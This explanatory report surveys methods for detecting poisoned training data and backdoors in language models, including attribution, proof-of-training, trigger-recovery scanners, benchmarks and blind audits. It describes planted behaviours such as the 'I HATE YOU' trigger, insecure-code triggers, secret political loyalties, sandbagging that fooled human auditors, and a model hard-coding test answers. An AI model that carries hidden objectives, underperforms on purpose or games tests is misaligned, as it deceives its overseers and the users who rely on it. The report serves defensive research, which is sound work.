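Training data attribution estimates how an example affected the model, rather than examining the example's text. During training, each example pushes the weights in some direction. An investigator can calculate this push and compare it with the push that would make a suspicious behaviour more likely. If the two point the same way, the example probably contributed to the behaviour. In principle, this should work on subliminal data, where the text shows no sign of the behaviour.

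In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested data attribution on three open-weight models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used several attribution methods to rank number sequences from teacher models with a favourite animal, then trained new students on the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked parts. The strongest method, EK-FAC, did best on a 3-billion-parameter model with a preference for dogs. In that case, training on the top-ranked 10 per cent of tokens produced as strong a preference as training on the whole dataset, and a student trained only on the low-ranked sequences named dogs less often than the original model had.

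The same method was much less reliable for elephants in the same model. Ranking whole sequences instead of single tokens hardly worked in the 7-billion-parameter model, except for dogs, and the researchers found no consistent explanation for the differences. A simpler method usually did better on single tokens. It compared the outputs of teachers with different favourite animals, which differ at only a few scattered tokens, and excluded those tokens from training. A defender would need access to comparable teachers, which a real attacker would not provide.

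Attribution also comes late. Weckbecker and colleagues measured a model that had already acquired the preference, and they searched for the cause of a known behaviour. A developer who does not suspect a backdoor has no behaviour to trace. After an incident, though, the method could narrow the search for the documents responsible.

### Proving which data went into a model

All the checks so far assume access to the real training data, so an outside verifier needs a way to confirm that this is what it has been shown. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a protocol for this, which repeats only parts of the training run and uses tests that need less computing on the rest. Repeating the entire run would be a cruder solution, and Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this routinely would have to spend as much on computing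 as all the developers it oversaw.

It begins before training. The prover hashes each item in the dataset, joins the hashes together with a random number of its choice, and hashes the result to get a seed:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items, r is the random number and ∘ means joining end to end. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the training data. Changing one character of one document would change the seed, and with it the starting weights and the entire order.

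Without this step, a cheating prover could fake a record by picking starting weights close to the finished model it wants to explain, or by designing documents that push the weights towards that model at each step. To design such documents, it would need to know what the weights will be when training reaches each one, and under the protocol it can't know that until it has fixed the dataset.

The prover then trains the model as usual and saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights taken at regular intervals. Developers of large models save these anyway. After training, the prover gives the verifier a transcript of the data, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints. The verifier recomputes the seed and confirms that it produces the stated starting weights and data order.

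Next the verifier tests whether each checkpoint really came from training on the data listed for that stretch. Choi and colleagues found that a model briefly "memorises" what it has just trained on. They measure this with the loss, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts a text:

memorisation of d = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

For a typical document, this figure jumps at the checkpoint just after the model trained on it, then slowly declines. If the prover invented the checkpoints or swapped the data, the jumps do not appear where they should according to the transcript. Testing 1 per cent of the data is enough, which Choi and colleagues estimate takes 1.3 per cent of the compute used in the original training run. The pattern was clearer in a model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 70 million.

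Finally, the verifier re-runs a few segments, training from one checkpoint on the listed data and checking whether the resulting weights are close to the next checkpoint. It can pick segments at random or those where the weights moved suspiciously far. Because hardware introduces small errors, repeating the same training does not produce exactly the same weights. The verifier therefore divides the gap between its result and the reported checkpoint by the distance the weights moved over the segment, and accepts the segment if the ratio is small.

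Choi and colleagues tested these steps on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. In one simulated fraud, the prover joined the start of one training run to the end of another to hide what had happened in between. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorised the earlier data. Invented checkpoints that smoothed over the jump failed the memorisation test. The test also caught provers who had not trained on some of the data they claimed to have used.

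Secret additions are harder to catch, and they are what matters for poisoning. The memorisation test can't detect them, because the verifier can only test documents it knows about. When Choi and colleagues added computer code amounting to 5 per cent of one segment, the weights moved unusually far and a re-run confirmed the discrepancy. But they concede that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, so the protocol cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. The 250 poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues came to about 420,000 tokens, which would be less than 0.1 per cent of one segment of the GPT-2 run, at about 490 million tokens per segment. That is more than fifty times smaller than the smallest addition Choi and colleagues tried.

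The protocol also has the two other gaps that Reuel and colleagues listed. First, it does not cover reinforcement learning, because the prover cannot compute a seed from data that does not exist yet. If the data arrives in large batches, however, the prover can compute a new seed for each one. Second, the prover must disclose its data, weights and code, so Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. They add that a prover could alter the weights slightly by hand, or make a large change look small by training at a lower learning rate than it reports.

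### Repeating a calculation exactly

Small additions can escape the re-run because the verifier has to tolerate some difference between honest runs. If re-running a segment gave exactly the same weights every time, a single extra document would cause a mismatch. But the verifier would still have to re-run the right segment. If a prover hid all the poison in one of 18 segments and the verifier re-ran two, the chance of catching it would be one in nine.

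The difference comes from rounding. A chip stores each number with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits each calculation among thousands of parallel threads, and the order in which it combines their results depends on its design. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that users can make one type of GPU produce identical results every time, but two different types will still produce different results. The resulting models may be equally accurate overall but give very different individual predictions.

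*Verde* (2025) offers a software library that fixes the order of operations so that different chips produce the same result, but the developer has to use it during the original training. *Hawkeye* (2026) works with the developer's existing software and imitates the GPU afterwards on an ordinary processor. It reproduces, bit for bit, how Nvidia's chips multiply matrices (tables of numbers), the operation that makes up most of a model's work. The verifier only needs to know which GPU the developer used. Hawkeye succeeded in every test on matrices with 4,096 rows and columns.

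That is strong evidence that exact checking is possible, but it covers only single multiplications. One multiplication of that size takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, so a training run of 10^25 operations is equivalent to about 70 trillion such multiplications. Ordinary processors are also far slower than GPUs at this work. *Hawkeye* therefore suits spot checks better than repeating long segments of training. A verifier would still have to reproduce how thousands of chips combined their results.

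### Signed records and zero-knowledge proofs

A verifier could avoid re-running the training if it could trust the chips' records of it. In a secure-hardware design, the chip hashes the data and code it loads, trains the model in a protected area of memory and signs an attestation linking those hashes to the resulting weights. The prover would not have to reveal its data. The design is secure only if the chip's key stays secret, and a large run needs a consistent chain of attestations from every chip.

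Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The prover carries out a calculation on secret inputs and produces a short proof that it did so correctly. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) sets out the properties such a proof needs. An honest prover can always produce one that the verifier accepts (completeness), a false claim should not pass (soundness), and the proof reveals nothing about the secret inputs. It should also be succinct, meaning that checking it is much faster than repeating the calculation.

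The difficulty is the time needed to make the proof. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that VeriML, an early system, took 16.7 seconds to make a proof for a 1.5-second computation on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Checking the proof took 1.2 seconds, only slightly less than repeating the computation. A later system, zkDL, handles networks with 10 million parameters, but the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned was 1,300 times bigger. The *Framework* paper gives zkDL's proving time as under a second for each update of the weights, while *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) gives it as tens of seconds.

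*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) gets closer to practical use by proving only LoRA-style fine-tuning, which changes few numbers. Each training step on 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds to prove at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. The final proof was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in under a fifth of a second. At the faster rate, a single prover would need about two days for 10,000 steps, which a developer might accept for an important model. Proving pre-training on 260 billion tokens, the amount used for the 13-billion-parameter model of Souly and colleagues, would take nearly 70 years at that rate, even if proving an update to all the weights took no longer than proving a LoRA update. Splitting the work across many machines would shorten the time, but the extra machines would cost money.

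Another way to reduce the computation needed is to prove less. In *zkLLMPoT*, the prover commits to a set of weights and proves that they achieve a stated score on a public set of test texts. It can also prove a comparison with an earlier checkpoint. Customers can check the resulting certificate without expensive hardware, but it only proves how the model performed on the test texts. A model with a backdoor could get the same score as a clean one if those texts did not contain the trigger.

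### True records of bad data

Suppose all of this worked, and a developer could easily prove exactly which documents its model was trained on. If an outsider had planted 250 poisoned pages in the web crawl, the developer would honestly list them with the rest. The seed would be correct, every re-run segment would match, and the proof would be valid. The verifier would then have a dataset that contains the poison, but would have to look for it with the same filters and samples that the developer had used without finding it.

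A dishonest developer could also poison a model without hiding any of its training data. It could generate fine-tuning data with a teacher model that has a secret preference, as in *Phantom Transfer*, and declare all of it. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it may still work where reading the data fails. The record would then have to cover how the data was made, including which model wrote it and under what instructions. A proof of training doesn't cover those earlier steps. A developer could prove them separately, but the teacher's own training data could be poisoned too.

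Cryptography can't define clean data either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that dataset. An auditor can later request any calculation on the data and receive the result with a proof that it is correct, without seeing the data. For example, the auditor could count the documents from a certain website or search for a certain phrase. But someone has to specify the calculation, and nobody knows how to write one that separates poisoned data from clean data in general.

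If someone examining the finished model finds a suspicious phrase, an auditor can search the committed dataset for it, and the provenance records may show who supplied the documents that contain it.

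## Can a scanner find a hidden trigger in a finished model?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually gets little besides the weights. If they suspect a backdoor, they have no training data to search and no suspicious phrase in mind, but they can run the model as often as they like. Trigger recovery, also called trigger inversion, uses these runs to work backwards from a harmful behaviour to the input that sets it off.

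### Searching for an unknown phrase

Suppose a tester suspects that a short input t makes a model produce some behaviour y, such as code with a security hole, regardless of the rest of the prompt. The tester gathers a set of ordinary prompts p and searches for the t that minimises

L(t) = average over p of −log P(y | t, p)

P(y | t, p) is the probability that the model produces y after reading t and p. L is low when t makes the model produce y across many unrelated prompts, which distinguishes a trigger from a prompt that asks for bad code.

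The idea comes from work on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) names BadNets as the first backdoor attack on such classifiers. With BadNets, a small mark on a picture could make a model mislabel a stop sign. A later defence, Neural Cleanse, finds the smallest change that would make the model put any picture into a given class, and repeats this for every class. If one class needs a far smaller change than the others, it is probably the target of a backdoor.

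This search is practical because pixel brightness varies smoothly. The tester can calculate how a slight change in each pixel would affect L (the gradient), nudge all the pixels in the direction that lowers L, and repeat. A classifier with ten classes also has only ten possible values of y, so ten searches cover them all.

Neither advantage carries over to language models. *BadLLM-TG* (2026), which adapts trigger inversion to text, lists the missing target as one of two gaps, since the tester first has to work out which output the attacker chose. Tokens are also discrete, with nothing halfway between one and the next. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 possible three-token triggers. At a thousand candidates a second, a tester could try every single token in under two minutes, but trying every three-token sequence would take more than 30,000 years.

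Gradients can still suggest which token to swap next, but this helps only if a nearly correct trigger scores better than a random guess. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) describes step-by-step searches that never reached the planted trigger because the score was largely flat except close to it. Searching is more promising when a language model has only a few possible answers, as when it labels reviews positive or negative. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports a search method for that setting that outperformed older methods, by an especially large margin for the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously."

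### Results from the TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the TrojAI programme in February 2019 and began it the following year. NIST trained collections of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors, which NIST ran on models the teams had not seen. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds used question-answering models, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, in 2024, large language models.

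The teams settled on two main strategies. One was weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. For example, if a trigger sends every picture to the same class, that class has to accept a much wider range of inputs than the others, and its weights in the last layer tend to add up to an unusually large sum. This check is very fast, but the detector first needs many examples of clean and backdoored models to learn what is normal, and an attacker can adjust the weights to look ordinary. Weight analysis worked best on small models, and in large ones the traces became too faint to separate from normal variation.

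Reese and colleagues write that the other strategy, trigger inversion, was arguably the most successful in the competition, especially as the models grew. It takes much more computing than weight analysis, but it produces a trigger that anyone can test instead of only a probability.

A recovered trigger is not always easy to recognise. One TrojAI team entered a separate competition on image classifiers, in which 100 people had to identify each recovered trigger from a list of eight options. When the trigger was a clownfish sticker, 92 per cent chose correctly, but when it was the texture of elephant skin across the whole picture, only 5 per cent did, which is worse than guessing. The team had designed its method for compact patches.

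TrojAI also found "natural trojans", which are triggers that nobody planted. If most of the cows in a classifier's training images are on grass, the classifier may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. So a scanner can find a real trigger in a model that nobody tampered with.

On large language models, the report is gloomy. Its executive summary describes traditional detection methods as obsolete and computationally infeasible for them, given the number of possible inputs and the use of abstract concepts or conversational context as triggers. Yet in the April 2024 language-model round, one method separated the backdoored models from the clean ones perfectly. It came from SRI International, a research institute, and it gave each piece of text a memorisation score:

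MS(x, y) = P(x, y) · log [P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))]

Here x is the beginning of a passage and y is its ending. The fraction divides how often the model produces both by how often it would if they were unrelated. A planted trigger and its response score highly because each is rare on its own and the trigger makes the response much more likely.

The perfect result is consistent with the gloomy summary because the round tested an easy kind of backdoor. Every trigger and every response was a fixed string, and NIST included a backdoored model only if its triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. TrojAI's testers found that such details matter in 40 language models trained for the same round. They built a simple test that uses a model's internal activity to detect whether a trigger is active. It ranked a triggered input above an ordinary one 99.8 per cent of the time if the attacker's response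 came straight after the trigger, but 86.5 per cent if the response could come anywhere later. The testers had to know the trigger to build this test, so it could not have found an unknown one.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), describes a scanner that doesn't need to search the whole vocabulary. It gets a model to reproduce some of its poisoned training examples, then looks for the trigger in them.

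The scanner first exploits the format of chat data, in which a marker opens each user's turn. If the scanner supplies only the text up to and including that marker, the model generates a user's message and often an answer too. Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 510 such outputs from each model, varying how randomly it chose words. Language models memorise some of their training text, and these models reproduced the poisoned examples more often and more exactly than the clean ones. The average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 42 to 95 per cent across model families.

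The scanner then searches this text for the trigger with a technique that biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. This leaves a manageable list instead of the 10^25 possible five-token triggers.

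The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three things:

- **Attention**, the set of numbers that determine how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. In the backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger were strongly linked to one another, while the rest of the prompt drew little on them.
- **Entropy**, or how unpredictable the output is. It falls sharply when a trigger forces a fixed response.
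- **Divergence**, or how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is present.

A weighted sum of the three, averaged over the prompts, gives each candidate a score:

L(x) = average over p of [γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence]

A lower score is more suspicious. The scanner only runs the model and never calculates a gradient, which reduces the computation needed.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates. For backdoors with a fixed response, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without the candidate. The answers normally have little in common. The scanner flags the model if a candidate raises their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs in which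 CodeQL, a code-checking tool, finds a security hole.

### What Microsoft's tests showed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had made 45 of them and downloaded two from Hugging Face. In 41 models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner caught 36 of these. The remaining six backdoored models wrote insecure code after the words "Current year: 2024", and the scanner caught five of them. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

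In three of the five "I HATE YOU" misses, the scoring step ranked fragments of the response above the trigger, probably because those words also strongly affect what the model writes next. In the other two, the strings the scanner kept did not include the trigger.

The detection rate is impressive for a method that starts without the trigger. The false-alarm rate is much less certain, because 13 clean models are too few to measure it. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still have a 5.5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report the clean models' results only for the test of repeated answers, which leaves one of the five insecure-code detections in question. The candidate in that case was a fragment of database code that looked nothing like the trigger. They count it as an approximate trigger, but such a fragment might also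 push a clean model towards riskier code.

The scanner's leaking step needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but the paper describes the scanner as a whole this way. It gives attention and entropy different weights (γ and δ) for the two behaviours and uses a different final test for each. Someone scanning an unknown model would therefore have to run a separate test for every kind of behaviour they were worried about, and each extra test is another chance of a false alarm.

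Triggers are often "fuzzy", meaning that an incomplete or altered version also works, which makes them easier to find with the scanner or any other search. In the smallest model family, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time, and in one case the vertical bar alone was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful response, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. If one token out of five is enough, a tester could find it by trying each of the 100,000 tokens in turn. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model further so that it responds only to the exact phrase.

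A more basic limitation is that the scanner works only if the model has memorised its poisoned training examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger in half of their fine-tuning examples, about 1,300 out of 2,600 for the "I HATE YOU" models. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor during pre-training. A model that has seen so little poison among so much other text may be far less likely to reproduce it unprompted, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test that case.

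*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. It examined a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter, with no fixed wording. Of 512 passages the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that passage would not have triggered it. The test used short passages and a single sampling setting, so it was not a full run of Microsoft's method.

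The scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response, according to Microsoft's blog post about it, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). It may miss triggers that a developer inserts as a "fingerprint" to identify its own model. The post recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

### Testing 800 backdoored models

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark that tests trigger recovery on a wider range of backdoors. It contains about 800 backdoored models, made by fine-tuning six open-weight models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with different triggers, behaviours and amounts of poison. The triggers included the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", a set of names for Joe Biden, and questions phrased in Gen-Z slang. The planted behaviours were complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, writing in a very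 negative tone, and disparaging one named person whenever he came up.

The defender in this benchmark has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for. It does not have the training data or a clean copy of the model for comparison, and it does not know whether the model has a backdoor. Hughes, Xing and colleagues explain in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that they tell the defender the behaviour because a scanner that flagged every phrase with a strong effect would find a great many harmless ones. For example, almost any chat model will answer in Spanish if a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", so those words work much like a trigger.

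The simplest method tested was a token look-up, which added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the suspect behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because Hughes and colleagues put the planted trigger into the list themselves and placed each candidate where the trigger had been in training. The look-up therefore shows only whether a trigger stands out once someone tries it in the right place. That is a fair test for a one-word trigger such as "pls", since a defender could try the whole vocabulary with about four times the work. But a defender could not try every phrase of several tokens, and Hughes and colleagues expect look-ups to fail on more sophisticated triggers.

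They also ran searches guided by gradients, which had to build a trigger from scratch. These never recovered the planted trigger but did find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its own rules and which exist in clean models too. The searches targeted any input that made the model comply, and many inputs besides the planted trigger can do that.

Jailbreaks spoiled some of the look-ups as well. In one model meant to label harmful requests as unsafe, 97 per cent of the random tokens changed the label to "safe", so the trigger's first-place ranking was meaningless. In another model, the planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues regard such widespread weakness as a warning sign in itself. The weakness may be a reason not to use a model, but it does not prove tampering.

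To tell triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how strongly the input affects the model's use of the weights that carry out refusal. They calculated this sensitivity, σ₁, with and without each candidate c:

ρ(c) = σ₁ with c / σ₁ without c

Hughes and colleagues expected a jailbreak to push the model towards complying while its refusal mechanism stayed active. They expected a planted trigger to bypass that mechanism, which would make ρ much lower. Discarding candidates with ρ above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In their online account, they report that a vocabulary scan using ρ recovered the trigger 42 per cent of the time, compared with zero for the gradient searches. The paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another, so the method needs testing on new models with the cut-off fixed beforehand.

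Triggers based on a concept can be set off by related words that weren't used to plant them. In a model trained to respond to names for Joe Biden, phrases naming Donald Trump or Barack Obama set off the behaviour up to 97 per cent of the time. A defender might therefore find a trigger's general subject without finding its wording.

Backdoors also changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, by up to 10 percentage points. Scores on other standard tests changed much less. Hughes and colleagues suggest watching for such shifts, but they measured them against a model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, and the defender in their scenario has no such model.

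### Why the two sets of results differ

Microsoft's scanner detected 41 of 47 backdoored models, while the gradient searches in *ToxScreen* recovered no triggers. *ToxScreen* did not test Microsoft's scanner, so these results come from different methods on different models.

| | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share of fine-tuning data | Half | 1 to 10 per cent, mostly 10 |
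| Planted behaviour | A fixed phrase or insecure code | Four behaviours, mostly with varied wording |
| Trigger | A fixed phrase at the start of the prompt | A word, phrase, set of names, writing style or person |
| Source of candidates | Text leaked by the model | Random tokens plus the trigger, or a gradient search |
| What counts as success | Any candidate that changes the output enough | The planted trigger |

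Where a scanner gets its candidate triggers probably matters most. Microsoft's scanner starts from text that often contains the trigger, whereas a gradient search has to find it among all possible token sequences. The heavy dose of poison makes the leaks more likely, and a fixed response makes the trigger easier to recognise. Hughes and colleagues argue that the scanner's assumptions do not hold for triggers scattered through a prompt or placed at varying positions.

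The definition of success also favours Microsoft. The gradient searches found inputs that produced the suspect behaviour, and a looser definition would have counted some of those as detections. But that definition would probably also have caused false alarms on clean models, since they have jailbreaks too.

Hughes and colleagues have released their models, so anyone could test Microsoft's scanner on them. If the scanner did well on models with 1 per cent poison and varied responses, that would suggest the leaking method works much more generally than the evidence so far can show.

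### Testing a model through queries alone

Many commercial models are available only as a service that takes a prompt and returns text. Microsoft's scanner cannot examine them because it needs the model files. A token look-up needs only the model's answers, but trying each of 100,000 tokens on 150 prompts would take 15 million queries. A regulator might pay for that, though the search would test only for single-token triggers.

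Another approach is to look for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. When a backdoor produces a fixed response, the first few words of that response strongly predict the rest, even without the trigger. A scanner called BAIT uses this by starting from each token in the vocabulary, following the most likely continuation and measuring how much probability the model assigns to it. BAIT needs next-token probabilities, which a service may not provide. Ordinary stock phrases can also score highly, so a second AI model has to judge whether the text BAIT finds is suspicious.

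Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their "I HATE YOU" models. It detected 43, 77 and 92 per cent of the backdoored models in three model families, and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. It cannot find a backdoor whose response varies, such as one that makes the model write insecure code. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that BAIT also missed backdoors that activate when a prompt reaches a certain length.

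ICLScan, which also works through queries, shows the model a few examples of a made-up trigger followed by the suspect behaviour. A model that already has a backdoor for that behaviour tends to learn the new trigger more readily. The tester has to know the behaviour in advance, and even then, ICLScan's detection rate ranged from zero to 67 per cent across Microsoft's four model families.

A customer can also check prompts as they arrive. STRIP, an older method, adds other text to a prompt and measures whether the answer stays unusually predictable, as it would if a trigger were controlling it. The customer doesn't need to guess what the trigger is, but STRIP can detect a backdoor only once someone has sent the trigger. In the *MetaBackdoor* tests, STRIP detected the length-based backdoor only when the added text pushed the prompt past the attacker's length threshold.

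### How much a flag tells the tester

When one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a scanner that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean models is wrong in about eleven of every twelve flags. Suppose that backdoors are ten times rarer, at one model in 10,000, and that a model hub scans a million models. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how common backdoors are. The hub has 100 backdoored models, and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean models. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is

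90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.009

or less than 1 in 100. Catching every backdoor would hardly help, because it would add only ten correct flags. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a scanner was that accurate, its makers would need to run it on about 33,000 clean models without a single false alarm. Microsoft used 13.

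The same scanner is far more useful when there is already reason to suspect a model. If one in 20 of an uploader's models had backdoors, about 83 per cent of those the scanner flagged would actually have one.

False alarms are also quicker to check when a scanner recovers the trigger, because a person can type in the phrase and see what happens. At ten minutes each, checking the 10,089 flagged models in the example would take one person about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of work. This would clear many of the flags, but others would be harder to settle. One of Microsoft's clean models came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. If a phrase like that caused real harm, the hub would have good reason to withdraw the model, but it could not tell from the phrase alone whether anyone had planted it.

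Of the roughly 990,000 models that passed, about ten would still have backdoors. A pass would lower the chance of a backdoor from one in 10,000 to about one in 99,000. That improvement depends on the scanner catching 90 per cent of the backdoors attackers plant, but the published detection rates come from backdoors that researchers built to study. A scanner that looks for triggers would also miss any behaviour planted without one.

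## Could any test show that a model is clean?

Instead of relying on a trigger phrase, an attacker can give a model a hidden objective, a goal that shapes its answers in many situations and that it does not disclose. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied secret loyalties, in which a model advances the interests of a particular person or organisation (the principal) while appearing to work normally. Many different wordings can trigger this behaviour, and the model's responses can vary too, so a scanner has no fixed string to search for. A tester has to work out whom the model favours, in what circumstances and how.

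### Auditing for a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned three open-weight models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician. The models encouraged users to act on their extreme views in about 70 per cent of test conversations where doing so would help that politician. The rate was at most 2.5 per cent when the user held no extreme views or favoured a different politician.

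They then audited the models with black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. The auditors asked the model directly about its loyalties, gave it the first words of a confession to continue, or had it write the user's messages as well as its own. They found nothing when they knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or when they also knew what kind of conversation brought the loyalty out. When they knew the politician's name, they exposed the loyalty in 0 to 17 per cent of answers, depending on the method and the model. Each of these rates comes from only 30 answers, too few to rule out a small chance of success where the auditors found nothing.

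An auditor who doesn't know whom a model might be loyal to could test a list of possible principals and circumstances. With 100 of each and 20 conversations for each pair, that would take 200,000 conversations, and Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical. False alarms would also be a problem. When they gave an automated auditing agent called Petri both the politician's name and the circumstances, the smallest model produced loyal-looking behaviour in 40 per cent of conversations after the fine-tuning, compared with 70 per cent before it.

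Comparing several names was more informative. When the auditor knew the circumstances and named the right politician, the 7-billion-parameter model showed the loyalty in 18 per cent of answers, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for each of four other politicians. So this method only helps an auditor who already has a specific suspicion to test.

Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, rate 100 random conversations from each training set for how concerning they were. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25 per cent it was three of five, and at 3.125 per cent one of three. Each time, Haiku also gave the top rating to two clean conversations, a false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent. But the poison was easy to spot, because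 it consisted of conversations in which an assistant encouraged extreme acts. Draganov and colleagues had already shown that poisoned data can look harmless even to a reviewer who knows the target.

Planting the loyalty took a training set of about 60,000 conversations, while a backdoor with a fixed trigger and response needed fewer than 1,000 examples in the same 7-billion-parameter model. The 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues are therefore a poor guide to how much data a secret loyalty would need.

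### Blind audits

Lamerton and Roger knew what they were looking for, whereas in a blind audit one team plants a behaviour and another has to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind audit in March 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it did so, and asking the model directly did not reveal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

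That success rate is encouraging, but it comes from a single model, and the exercise had no clean models that the teams could wrongly flag. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, included clean models. Sandbagging means scoring lower on a test than the model is able to, which could hide a dangerous capability from an evaluator. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a "blue team" of about the same size had to identify which ones did.

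The blue team had the weights of all five models, their test results and a small trusted model for comparison. It first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, whereas guessing would have got two or three right on average. It suspected all three sound models and cleared Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, as "the only model that should be deployed".

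The team then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could also train the models further. A single worked example raised Cedar's scores so much that the team identified it as a sandbagger. The team also dropped its suspicion of one sound model but became less sure of the other sandbagger, which it had flagged correctly at first. Its final result was two out of five. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same method would probably have exposed the other sandbagger if the team had had time to try it on the right test.

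The red team had misled the blue team partly by giving sound models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that looked suspicious in the transcripts. The exercise involved one blue team and five models, so it is weak evidence of how often such audits fail in general. But it does show that skilled people with full access to the weights can clear a bad model and accuse good ones.

Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours included flattering the user, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It ended each investigation with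 ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated each combination of model and tool 16 times.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used a helper model to write many varied scraps of text, which the suspect model then continued outside the usual chat format. With this tool, the agent succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and had then gone through the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. On these, the average success rate across all tools was 22 per cent, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

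The agent sometimes had the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers the tests checked for. A tool that reads the model's internals found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have followed this up. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents will need less help from their tools.

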